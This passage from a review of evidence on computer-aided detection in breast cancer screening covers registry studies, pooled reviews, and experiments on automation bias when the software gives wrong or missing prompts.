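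Before-and-after comparisons can be misleading. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) reports that the unadjusted cancer detection rate at the adopting facilities fell from 3.6 to 3.2 per 1,000 after they installed CAD, and that the rate for invasive cancers fell from 2.8 to 2.3. The adjusted odds ratio for detection was 1.01, so the fall was probably due to changes over time in the women who came for screening, or in how often cancer occurred, rather than to CAD making radiologists miss cancers. Similar changes could have affected the results from Pittsburgh, Columbia and Charlotte in either direction.

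In 2013 Fenton's group published a study of 409,459 mammograms from 163,099 women in Medicare aged 67 to 89. The mammograms dated from 2001 to 2006, when CAD use among these women rose from 3.6% to 60.5%, according to NEJM Clinician. Women screened with CAD were more likely to be diagnosed with DCIS, but no more likely to be diagnosed with invasive cancer.

This study also had a result in favour of CAD. Doctors were more likely to find invasive cancer at an early stage if the screening had used CAD, according to Science Codex's *Computer-aided Detection Finds Invasive Breast Cancer Earlier, Increases Diagnostic Tests in Women*. Women without cancer also had more further testing when CAD was used. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study* gives odds ratios of 1.28 for diagnostic mammography, 1.07 for ultrasound and 1.10 for biopsy. The finding on stage conflicts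 with the 2011 study, in which CAD made no difference to stage or tumour size.

### Lehman's study of digital mammography

Lehman and colleagues had better data for judging CAD in everyday practice after digital mammography had replaced film. They analysed 625,625 digital screening mammograms from five registries, taken from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists, at 66 facilities, read 495,818 of the mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. Of the 323,973 women screened, 3,159 were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening.

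| | With CAD | Without CAD | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% | 0.81 (0.60–1.10) |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% | 1.02 (0.94–1.11) |
| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% | 0.96 (0.89–1.04) |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.06 | 4.10 | 0.99 (0.84–1.15) |
| Invasive cancers detected per 1,000 | 2.91 | 3.05 | 0.92 (0.77–1.08) |
| DCIS detected per 1,000 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 1.39 (1.03–1.87) |
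| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 1.14 (0.87–1.50) |

The only significant difference was that radiologists using CAD found about one more case of DCIS in every 4,000 women. This fits the software's strength in detecting calcifications, a common sign of DCIS. The same pattern had appeared in Fenton's studies. Finding more DCIS would be a benefit if it led to fewer invasive cancers later, but one year of follow-up is too short to show that.

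Unlike the earlier registry studies, this one found no increase in recalls. Radiologists may have learned by then to dismiss false prompts, or newer software may have produced fewer of them.

Non-Hispanic white women accounted for 83% of the mammograms read with CAD and 49% of those read without it. In the CAD group, 73% of women had last been screened about a year before, compared with 58% in the other group. Recent screening lowers measured sensitivity because the previous screen has already removed the easier cancers. In Fenton's 2007 data, sensitivity was 77% for women screened about a year before and 88% for those screened about two years before. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for race and time since the last mammogram, so these differences should not account for the lower sensitivity with CAD unless the adjustment was incomplete.

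A separate ROC analysis used the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram from a woman with cancer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the area under the part of the curve covering realistic false-recall rates was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without it, a statistically significant difference.

### The 107 radiologists who read both ways

Of the 271 radiologists, 82 always used CAD, 82 never did and 107 used it for some mammograms, often because they worked at several sites. Comparing each of the 107 radiologists' readings with and without CAD removes fixed differences in skill between radiologists. In this group, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Specificity did not differ significantly (90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without).

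The odds of catching a cancer were about 5 to 1 with CAD (83.3% caught, 16.7% missed) and 8.6 to 1 without it (89.6% caught, 10.4% missed). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.53, with a confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.97. Lehman called this result "even more troubling" in Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), and suggested that radiologists might be ignoring suspicious lesions that CAD had not marked.

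Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis. When researchers examine many subgroups, some are likely to show a difference by chance, and the interval's upper limit of 0.97 is only just below 1, the value that means no effect.

The comparison is also based on few cancers. The 107 radiologists read 337,572 mammograms with CAD but only 45,990 without it, or about 430 each without CAD. At the study's overall cancer rate, the mammograms read without CAD would include about 225 cancers, or two per radiologist. The gap of 6.3 percentage points would then amount to about 14 cancers.

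Comparing each radiologist with themselves also does not remove differences between sites and years. A radiologist might work without CAD at a hospital and with CAD at a clinic whose patients differ. The analysis adjusted for women's age, race and time since their last mammogram, but not for the year. These radiologists also recalled slightly more women when they worked without CAD, so greater caution could explain some of their higher sensitivity without it.

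The subgroup result is therefore a reason to run an experiment, which could test far more directly whether missing prompts make readers overlook cancers. The full sample also shows no sign of a large benefit from CAD, so the case against one does not depend on the subgroup result.

### Objections and replies

The dispute began with Fenton's first paper and continued for years. In 2009 the journal *Radiology* published two opposing articles by breast radiologists. Robyn Birdwell wrote in her title that "the preponderance of evidence" supported CAD, while Liane Philpotts asked in hers whether CAD could be detrimental.

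Supporters of CAD argued in 2007 that Fenton had studied beginners. Radiologists recall more women when they first use CAD, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2007), and some in the study had used it for only two months. Yee adds that the readers in Fenton's study had read an average of 821 examinations with CAD, compared with 13,201 for Gromet's. Fenton told Ridley that leaving out each facility's first three months had not changed the results, that the effects had not faded over time, and that an 18-month learning curve would itself be important. Lehman and colleagues later left out each radiologist's first year with CAD and again found no difference.

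Experience may still explain part of the disagreement about false alarms, since the increase in recalls shrank from 31 per 1,000 women in Fenton's first study to 5 in his second and disappeared in Lehman's. Cancer detection did not improve over the same period.

The 2007 study was fairly criticized for its small number of adopting facilities, and its 156 cancers provided little evidence about sensitivity. Its gain in sensitivity was uncertain, and the larger studies did not find a clear gain either. Lehman's sample had 2,520 cancers among the mammograms read with CAD, and sensitivity was slightly lower with CAD than without it.

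Critics also objected to the age of the software. The radiologist Michael Linver raised this about Fenton's second study, which used data from 1998 to 2006, and found it hard to believe that newer products did not help the average radiologist (Yee, *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*). Bonnie Rush, a breast imaging consultant, suspected that scanned film had made the prompts worse (Yee). Lehman's study dealt with the objection about film, but its newest mammograms were six years old when it was published. Any study that waits for cancers to surface will evaluate software that manufacturers have since updated. Donald Berry, a statistician who wrote an editorial on Fenton's second study, thought that developers should improve CAD in experiments before exposing millions of women to it (Yee).

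Other objections concerned the comparison between facilities. Nishikawa told Diagnostic Imaging that the 2007 paper did not make clear how Fenton's group had adjusted for differences between the seven adopters and the other 36, and that the resulting ROC curve looked wrong. The critics disagreed about the direction of the bias. The magazine described the radiologists using CAD as more experienced, while Stamatia Destounis, of a breast clinic in Rochester, New York, told Ridley that they were less experienced. The study's data support Destounis, since radiologists with under ten years' experience read 27% of the mammograms at facilities using CAD and 17% at facilities that never used it.

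This objection weakens the ROC result more than the before-and-after result. The seven facilities had similar patients and radiologists in both periods, and their specificity went from above that of the other 36 to below it. Facilities with unusual results often move back towards the average, but that would not take them below it.

Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that CAD would look worse than it is if radiologists had saved it for difficult mammograms. Such selection seems unlikely to have had a large effect within a facility, because clinics that bought CAD generally used it on almost every mammogram. Six of the seven facilities that adopted CAD in Fenton's study used it for every screening mammogram, and the seventh used it for 80%. Mammograms could still have been harder to read at the facilities that bought CAD.

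Many radiologists blamed misuse of the software. Carl D'Orsi, a co-author of Fenton's 2007 study, told Diagnostic Imaging of reports that some colleagues were looking at the prompts first. Fenton replied that the study measured how radiologists in the community used CAD, which is what affects patients. If misuse caused the poor results, CAD might help readers who follow the instructions, but a clinic that buys it cannot assume its readers will.

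The argument over DCIS is mainly about how often and how quickly it progresses. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Ridley that most DCIS found by mammography becomes invasive, so the higher share of DCIS in Fenton's study was a success for CAD. Fenton answered that many of these lesions might grow so slowly that a woman would never learn of them, or might be found by later screening at an early invasive stage. None of the registry studies followed women long enough to settle this.

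### Why finding cancers sooner may not raise the detection rate

Nishikawa raised a more fundamental objection that applies to every comparison of detection rates before and after adoption. In the 2011 talk that AuntMinnie reported, Nishikawa asked the audience to imagine a population with 100 new cancers a year. Radiologists catch 80 of them that year and the other 20 at the next year's screen. After they adopt CAD, they miss half as many.

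| | Cancers present | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before CAD | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| Each later year with CAD | 110 | 100 | 10 |

The number of cancers detected rises from 100 to 110 in the first year and then returns to 100, although radiologists now miss half as many. If n cancers appear each year and readers miss a share m of them, they find (1 − m)n new cancers plus mn left over from the year before. The sum is n, whatever the value of m. A study that averages several years before and after adoption would therefore find almost no gain even if CAD worked well. The gain in Cupples's study faded in the second year, as this model predicts, though chance could also have produced that pattern.

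Sensitivity in the registry studies has a similar weakness. Follow-up lasts a year or until the next screen, so a cancer that the reader overlooks and catches at the next screen does not count as a miss. If radiologists detect 100 cancers and another 15 surface between screens, sensitivity is 87.0%. If CAD reveals nine more that would otherwise have been found at the next screen, sensitivity becomes 109 out of 124, or 87.9%. Detecting 9% more cancers adds less than one percentage point to sensitivity. Lehman's interval for sensitivity includes a gain of about one point, so the study does not rule out the 9.3% increase that Nishikawa calculated from sequential studies.

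The two kinds of study may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Sequential studies count cancers found because of prompts, including those that the next screen would have caught, whereas registry studies mostly measure whatever difference remains after the next screen has found those cancers.

However, Nishikawa's argument does not show that CAD works. If CAD helps radiologists find cancers sooner, fewer aggressive cancers should surface between screens (interval cancers), and tumours should be smaller at diagnosis. Lehman found slightly more interval cancers with CAD, though the difference could have been due to chance. Fenton's second study found no improvement in tumour size or stage, but his Medicare study of older women found that cancers were diagnosed at earlier stages with CAD.

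Average tumour size is also not a very sensitive test. Tumours in the 2011 study averaged about 19 millimetres. If CAD let radiologists find one cancer in ten when it was 5 millimetres smaller, that average would fall by only half a millimetre. The registry evidence is strong enough to reject a large benefit in routine use, but not a small one.

### What the pooled reviews combined

Paul Taylor and Henry Potts pooled ten studies that compared single reading with and without CAD, and 17 that compared double reading with single reading. *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* gives these 95% intervals for the odds ratios, where 1 means no change from a single reader:

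| Added to a single reader | Cancer detection | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | 0.96–1.13 | 1.09–1.12 |
| Second reader with arbitration | 1.02–1.15 | 0.92–0.96 |

The midpoint of the first interval is a gain in detection of about 4%, while recalls rose by about 10%. For a reader who recalls 84 women in 1,000 and finds 4 cancers, that would mean roughly 50 extra recalls for each extra cancer. The conference abstract *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) concluded that there were strong grounds for preferring double reading with arbitration.

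Taylor and Potts make a much stronger case about recalls than about detection. CAD clearly raised recalls, and arbitration clearly lowered them. The confidence intervals for cancer detection largely overlap, so they do not prove that a second reader finds more cancers than CAD does, even though one includes 1 and the other narrowly excludes it. Taylor and Potts also found that the effect on recalls varied considerably between studies, so a narrow interval such as 1.09 to 1.12 is hard to apply to any particular clinic.

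In 2012, Edward Azavedo and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient, based on almost entirely different studies from those Taylor and Potts had used. Their review, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, addressed only whether one reader with CAD could replace two. They excluded nine large studies because these compared CAD with a single reader, the comparison Taylor and Potts had pooled.

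Their rating was therefore based only on CADET II. In that trial, readers detected 7.02 cancers per 1,000 with CAD and 7.06 with double reading. The recall rate was higher with CAD, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points.

The review also lists Gromet's results and describes the difference in sensitivity between CAD (90.4%) and double reading (88.0%) as statistically significant. But with roughly 560 cancers in each period, chance could easily produce a gap of 2.4 points. Detection per 1,000 women was lower with CAD (4.20) than with double reading (4.46), so Gromet's data do not show that CAD is better than a second reader.

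A review's conclusion depends heavily on which study designs it includes. Nishikawa argued that the meta-analyses of CAD, including Taylor and Potts's, were invalid because they mixed before-and-after studies with sequential ones. Among the 11 largest studies, the average gain in detection was under 2% in before-and-after studies, which compare two periods, and 5.3% in sequential studies, which compare two readings of the same mammogram. Keeping only seven sequential studies raised the average gain to 9.3%.

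| Evidence | What it compares | Cancers detected with CAD | Recalls with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishikawa's seven studies | Same reader before and after prompts | +9.3% | +12.4% |
| Fenton, 2007 | Seven facilities, before and after adoption | +1% | +31% |
| Gromet, 2008 | Nine readers, before and after adoption | +2% | +4% |
| Fenton, 2011 | 90 facilities; detection adjusted, recalls before and after adoption | about +1% | +6% |
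| Lehman and colleagues | Mammograms with and without CAD, adjusted | −1% | −4% |

Nishikawa recommended excluding the before-and-after studies. This would remove the distortion from changing populations and from cancers that the next screen would catch, but it would leave only studies in which CAD cannot lower the number of cancers found. A pooled estimate from those studies measures what prompts can add for readers who follow the instructions. The registry figures include any loss from readers relying on the prompts, but that loss cannot be separated from the effects of differences between the women, the clinics and the years.

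## Experiments with wrong and missing prompts

To test whether wrong or missing prompts cause errors, researchers pick images that the software gets wrong, then compare readers who see its output with readers who do not.

These experiments test for automation bias, in which a person who would have been right unaided errs by relying on automated advice or the lack of it. The term comes from aviation. In 1998 Mosier and colleagues studied pilots in a simulated flight and distinguished errors of commission, acting on wrong advice, from errors of omission, failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues apply both terms to mammography in *Computer Aided Detection*. Recalling a healthy woman because of a false prompt is an error of commission, and clearing a woman with cancer because the software did not mark the tumour is an error of omission.

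### Twenty cancers without a correct prompt

Eugenio Alberdi's team at City University, London, studied the reliability of computer systems and wanted to know how often readers make mistakes when the software is wrong. They could not measure this from the British trial by Taylor and colleagues, because ImageChecker had failed to prompt only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers.

Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, half of them cancers. The software had correctly prompted 10 of the 30 cancers, placed prompts only in the wrong places on 11, and placed none on the other nine. Twenty readers (12 radiologists, seven radiographers and a breast clinician) read the set with the prompts. All had taken part in the earlier trial, where the software missed about five cancers per 60 cases. The researchers did not tell them that it would now miss 20. To hide the change, they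 kept the number of cases, the number of correct prompts and the share of normal cases with prompts close to those in the trial.

The readers recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% when readers used the software in the trial. Either the missing prompts had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard to see. The original plan had no unaided group, so the team recruited 19 other readers to interpret the same cases without prompts, and they recalled 68% of the cancers.

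| Software's output | Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly prompted | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, prompts only in the wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no prompts | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, at least one prompt | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no prompts | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The differences were statistically significant for both groups of missed cancers and for normal cases without prompts. So readers who saw no prompts on a case were less likely to recall the woman, whether or not she had cancer.

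Few readers seem to have noticed how badly the software was doing. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Of those ten, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

### How much of the gap came from the prompts

Six experienced readers from the unaided group reviewed all 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each tumour was, and from their answers the team classed six cancers as probably invisible. With those six excluded, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. The gap also remained for cancers with no prompts, at 33% with CAD and 54% without, but only five such cancers were left, because four of the six excluded cancers had no prompts.

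The published percentages imply that unaided readers recalled women with the four excluded cancers, which were invisible and unprompted, in about 36% of readings, compared with about 6% for readers with CAD. If the tumours really were invisible, the unaided readers must have reacted to something else, such as dense tissue or a poor film. Part of the gap between the groups would then reflect the unaided readers' greater willingness to recall women rather than better detection. The missing prompts may have made the readers with CAD less willing to recall, but the groups could also have differed from the start.

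Alberdi and colleagues could not randomise readers, because they planned the unaided readings only after seeing the first results. The unaided group had fewer radiologists (six, compared with 12), so better qualifications are unlikely to explain its lead. But it also did 9 points better on the 10 correctly prompted cancers, where the software should have helped the other group. This difference was not statistically significant. If it reflected a real difference between the groups, the effect of having no prompts would be about 12 points instead of 21.

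Two other groups avoided this problem by testing the same people with and without CAD. Taplin and colleagues (2006) had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms both ways, as Alberdi and colleagues recount in their chapter. With CAD, the radiologists caught more of the visible cancers that the software had marked and fewer of those it had missed. Zheng and colleagues also varied the accuracy of the prompts. Seven radiologists read mammograms in five conditions, one without prompts and four with different rates of missed cancers and false prompts. As the prompts became less accurate, the radiologists missed more cancers in the areas without prompts. This is stronger evidence that the prompts caused the misses, because the researchers used the same readers throughout and controlled how accurate the prompts were.

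### Gains for weaker readers and losses for stronger ones

The trial by Taylor and colleagues had found no average effect of CAD on 50 readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, re-analysed its data to see whether the average concealed opposite effects. They measured the difficulty of each cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD, and each reader's skill without CAD as

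skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, on a scale where 0 means recalling women at random and 1 means reading perfectly. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how likely a reader of a given skill was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without prompts.

CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less skilled readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8). It lowered the sensitivity of the six most skilled readers by 14.5 points on the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7). These changes amount to about 32 more correct recalls in 1,980 readings and about 13 fewer in 90.

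The software tended to miss the same cancers that people did. It correctly prompted 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. Without prompts, the most skilled readers recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the others 29%, so the best readers had more correct recalls to lose if they treated a missing prompt as evidence against cancer. Similarly, studies of spelling and grammar checkers have found that errors the software misses do more damage to the work of people with better language skills.

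But the result for the six readers is fragile. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs after seeing where the effects were. They also identified the best readers by their performance in the unaided session, and people picked for one good performance tend to do worse in the next, with or without software. The researchers thought this was unlikely to matter because skill scores were not significantly correlated with sensitivity, but the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08). They also found no significant effect on these readers when they looked separately at cancers with and without correct prompts, so the evidence linking the result to missing prompts is indirect.

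A more detailed analysis of the same trial supports the idea of opposite effects. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) examined the paper forms on which readers had marked each suspicious spot. About 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were based on a spot that was not the cancer, and this share was the same with and without CAD. Counting recalls alone therefore credits readers with some cancers they did not find.

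The researchers examined 82 cancerous spots in the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. For the 48 spots with a correct prompt, seeing the prompt raised the share of readers who called the spot suspicious by 2.0 percentage points. For the 34 without a correct prompt, using CAD lowered that share by 3.7 points. Both changes were statistically significant, but they nearly cancelled out, leaving a net loss of 0.4 points across all 82 spots. False prompts had a larger effect than correct ones, raising the share of readers who called a prompted but healthy spot suspicious by 4.9 points.

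This analysis measured skill across both sessions, which avoids favouring readers who happened to do well without CAD. The best 10 to 20% of readers again seemed to do worse with CAD, but this time on spots that the software had prompted correctly, so missing prompts cannot explain the result. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts distract the best readers, or that seeing so many false prompts leads them to discount a prompt on a doubtful spot.

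### Wrong advice from newer systems

Newer systems can assess a finding as well as mark its location. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues tested how radiologists respond when the assessment is wrong. According to Inside Precision Medicine, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. The researchers wrote a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

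Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops from the score with right suggestions to the score with wrong ones overstate the harm from wrong advice, because the first score already includes any help from a right suggestion. Without a suggestion, the radiologists might have scored somewhere between the two. A wrong category also does not always change a woman's care, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step. Still, very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

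People may respond similarly to wrong advice from a colleague. Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

In a smaller simulation, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with AI output that was deliberately wrong. A summary of *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports that automation bias occurred in 36.1% of these cases and that the least experienced radiologists were the most susceptible.

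False prompts affected mainly beginners in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 scans. Commercial software had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm on half of the scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. Before starting, they saw five examples in which the software was right, and when using it they had to look at its findings before the original images.

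The three inexperienced radiologists were certain that the falsely prompted spots were harmless in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from nine without the software to 21 with it. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software. The inexperienced radiologists also gained the most from correct prompts, with their sensitivity rising from 69% to 100%. Among all nine radiologists, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, and specificity stayed at 79%.

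Kim and colleagues could not detect errors of omission, because their experiment included no scans on which the software had missed an aneurysm. Their readers' comments suggest that such errors are possible. Many readers assumed that the makers had tuned a commercial product for high sensitivity, and worried little about what it might miss. Readers also finished faster with the software, in 136 seconds on average instead of 179.

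The closest modern counterpart to the 2004 experiment is *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with prompts from Lunit, a commercial deep-learning system. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them, or from 10 cancers to between five and six.

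The set also included 14 women without cancer on whom the software had placed false prompts. Readers recalled fewer of these women in the second session, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%. They should have recalled more if they were simply following the software. They may have become less willing to recall anyone the second time, which would account for part of the lost sensitivity. The session with AI always came second, so the design cannot separate the effect of AI from that of repetition. However, their willingness to recall would have to drop a great deal to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity, and the result agrees with those of Taplin and Zheng.

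### Less search, or silence taken as reassurance

Alberdi and colleagues offered two explanations for why readers missed cancers that the software did not mark. Readers may search an image less thoroughly when it has no prompts, and never see the tumour. Or they may see it, feel unsure, and take the missing prompt as a sign that it is harmless. The instructions for CAD forbid using a missing prompt this way, but a reader may not realise that it has influenced a close decision.

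In their later chapter, they also suggest that a reader who knows prompts will follow may clear a doubtful case at the first look, expecting the software to mark it if it matters. The reader still obeys the rules of sequential reading, because no recall is changed to a clearance, but the absence of a prompt has decided the case.

Readers can reasonably take some reassurance from the absence of prompts, up to a point. In the earlier study by Gilbert and colleagues, ImageChecker left 36% of normal examinations without a prompt. Suppose it also places no prompts for 10% of women with cancer, and that 5 in 1,000 women have cancer. The rate would then be about 7 in 1,000 among women with at least one prompt, only slightly above the overall rate, and about 1.4 in 1,000 among women with none. The absence of prompts is therefore much more informative than a prompt, but relying on it is dangerous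 when the reader has seen something suspicious that the software has not marked.

Several findings suggest that readers are reassured when CAD doesn't prompt. Alberdi's team found in the data from the British trial that readers who had been unsure about a normal case without CAD tended to move closer to clearing it with CAD. Researchers who watched readers using ImageChecker saw some cite the lack of a prompt as a reason not to recall.

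Eye tracking provides evidence that people search less of an image when they have prompts. In 2012 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked people without medical training to find a target hidden in noisy images. Those who used a simulated CAD system looked at a smaller part of each image. In the first of two experiments, they also missed more of the targets that the system had not marked. However, the participants had no expertise to rely on, and the images were not mammograms.

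Taib and colleagues found a similar but small change in how professional readers searched. On cancers that the software had missed, the readers' eyes came to rest about 6% less often, falling from 0.47 times per second without AI to 0.44 with it. Their sensitivity on the same cases fell by almost half. The change in search seems too small to explain that loss, so reassurance probably contributed more. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the readers' visual search changed only when the software was wrong.

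Prompts can also direct attention well. Hall (2025) reports on a study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without Transpara, another deep-learning system. With it, they looked longer at the areas containing lesions, and the area under the ROC curve rose by 4%, although sensitivity and specificity did not differ. Concentrating on the areas the software marks is efficient when the marks are correct, but it leaves less attention for a cancer the software has missed.

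Trainees' explanations suggest that AI output influences their readings in more than one way. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents explained why they revised a reading after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as trusting the AI more than their own judgement. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI.

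### A break-even sum

Whether CAD finds more cancers than it causes readers to miss depends on how often the software is right. Let q be the share of cancers that it correctly prompts. Suppose prompts add g percentage points to readers' sensitivity on those cancers, and that using CAD costs h points on the cancers the software misses. The overall change in sensitivity is

qg − (1 − q)h,

which is zero when q = h / (g + h).

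The 2004 experiment found a 21-point loss in detection for cancers the software failed to prompt. It did not measure a gain for correctly prompted cancers, but if that gain were 3 points, the software would have to find at least 21 / (3 + 21) = 87.5% of cancers to do no net harm. Among 500 cancers, software that finds 90% would help readers catch about 13 more and cause them to miss about 10. Software that finds 80% would help them catch 12 more and cause them to miss 21.

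Other figures give different thresholds:

| Source of the figures | Gain, in points | Loss, in points | Share of cancers the software must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed gain; 2004 loss on cancers with no prompts | 3 | 21 | 87.5% |
| Assumed gain; 2004 loss on all missed cancers judged visible | 3 | 15 | 83% |
| Larger assumed gain; 2004 loss on cancers with no prompts | 10 | 21 | 68% |
| Assumed gain; loss found by Taib and colleagues | 3 | 32 | 91% |
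| Both measured, for single spots, in the 2008 analysis | 2.0 | 3.7 | 65% |

The 21-point loss applies only to cancers with no prompts at all. The loss was 12 points when the software put prompts in the wrong places, and it averaged about 15 points over all 14 visible cancers that the software missed.

The British trial suggests that even 15 may be too high. ImageChecker correctly prompted 45 of the trial's 60 cancers (75%), and the readers' sensitivity did not change. At that rate, gains and losses balance only if the loss on each cancer the software missed is three times the gain on each one it prompted. A gain of 3 points would then go with a loss of 9. A loss of 21 would need a gain of 7, more than most tests of first-generation CAD on archived images found.

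The last row is the only one in which both numbers come from the same readers and cases. The software correctly prompted 59% of those spots, a little below the 65% threshold, which is why the net effect was slightly negative. But that analysis left out the cancers every reader recalled, which software also tends to find. Including them would raise the share of cancers the software finds and shrink the average gain and loss.

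The sum also leaves out healthy women. In the 2004 experiment, readers with CAD recalled 6% of the normal cases that had no prompts, compared with 12% for readers without it. If the absence of prompts has the same effect in a clinic, it spares some women needless tests, and a screening programme would have to weigh that benefit against the missed cancers.

### From the experiment to the clinic

The software had to make many errors for these experiments to measure the effect on readers. The software missed 20 of 30 cancers in the 2004 experiment and 14 of 40 in the one by Taib and colleagues, and Dratsch's team made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the main part of their test. Sánchez concludes that the experiments by Dratsch and Taib show that readers are susceptible to wrong output but don't give a realistic estimate of the effect's size.

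Errors of omission are much rarer in screening. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and the software misses 10% of the cancers, one examination in 2,000 contains a cancer the software has missed, and someone who reads 5,000 a year would see two or three. Even if the reader's detection rate for these cancers fell by 21 percentage points, that reader would miss about one extra cancer every two years, and correct prompts might make up for it. Nobody could detect this from one reader's results, but across a national programme with hundreds of readers it could amount to many cancers.

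When the software rarely makes errors, fewer cancers are at risk, but readers could be more likely to miss each one. Some researchers expect automation bias to fade as readers learn the software's weaknesses. Alberdi and colleagues call this view one-sided, because experience also teaches readers that the software is usually right when it shows no prompt. The readers in the 2004 experiment had learned to trust ImageChecker over only a few sessions. A reader in a clinic may go for months without seeing it miss a cancer, and may learn of a miss only years later, if at all.

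As in other tests on archived images, the setting may have changed how readers behaved. A study that Alberdi and colleagues cite found that radiologists' accuracy in tests correlates only weakly with their accuracy in clinical work. The high share of cancers is unlikely to explain the gap in the 2004 experiment, since both groups read the same cases. But responsibility for real patients might make readers search more carefully, or be more reluctant to overrule a false prompt. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up a software finding even if they doubted it, because they feared legal consequences.

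The way clinics organise their work can also make readers rely more on the absence of a prompt. In German breast screening, one deep-learning system labels examinations as normal in the worklist before anyone has read them. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, some radiologists read all the examinations labelled normal one after another, in a display designed for faster reading, and then switched to different software for the rest. They therefore knew how the AI had labelled an examination before they looked at the images, whereas readers in the 2004 experiment were told to examine the films first.

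The experiments also help interpret the registry result that troubled Lehman most, the 6.3-point lower sensitivity with CAD among the 107 radiologists who read both with and without it. If the software missed 15% of the cancers, readers' sensitivity for those cancers would have to fall by 42 points to lower their overall sensitivity by 6.3. That is twice the loss in the 2004 experiment, and the required loss would be larger if correct prompts helped at all. Missing prompts may have contributed to the difference, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

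## Why readers set aside correct advice

Readers also dismiss correct prompts. In a British clinic study by Khoo's team, readers overruled seven of nine correct prompts on cancers they had missed. In de Hoop's chest X-ray study, readers rejected 47 of 59 such prompts.

### Missed cancers that readers missed again

*Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa and colleagues, University of Chicago, 2012) measured this error in mammography. Eight radiologists read 300 film mammograms with and without CAD. According to Health Imaging's *AJR*, 66 of the mammograms contained a cancer that the original reader had missed but at least one of two reviewers could see in hindsight. The other 234 came from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two years.

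On average, the radiologists ignored 71% of the correct prompts. Their sensitivity still rose from 58% to 64%, and they recalled 85 of the 234 healthy women, up from 76, according to Diagnostic Imaging. A combined measure of accuracy, which also required them to locate the cancer, rose from 0.641 to 0.659, just short of statistical significance.

These figures imply that a typical radiologist missed about 28 of the 66 cancers without CAD and found about four more with it. If those four were the 29% of correct prompts that the radiologist accepted, the software had marked about 14 of the 28 missed cancers. Accepting all 14 prompts would have raised sensitivity to about 79%.

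However, a reader cannot accept every prompt. The software also placed about 600 false prompts on the 300 examinations, and the radiologists rightly ignored most of them. They had difficulty telling the few correct prompts from the many false ones.

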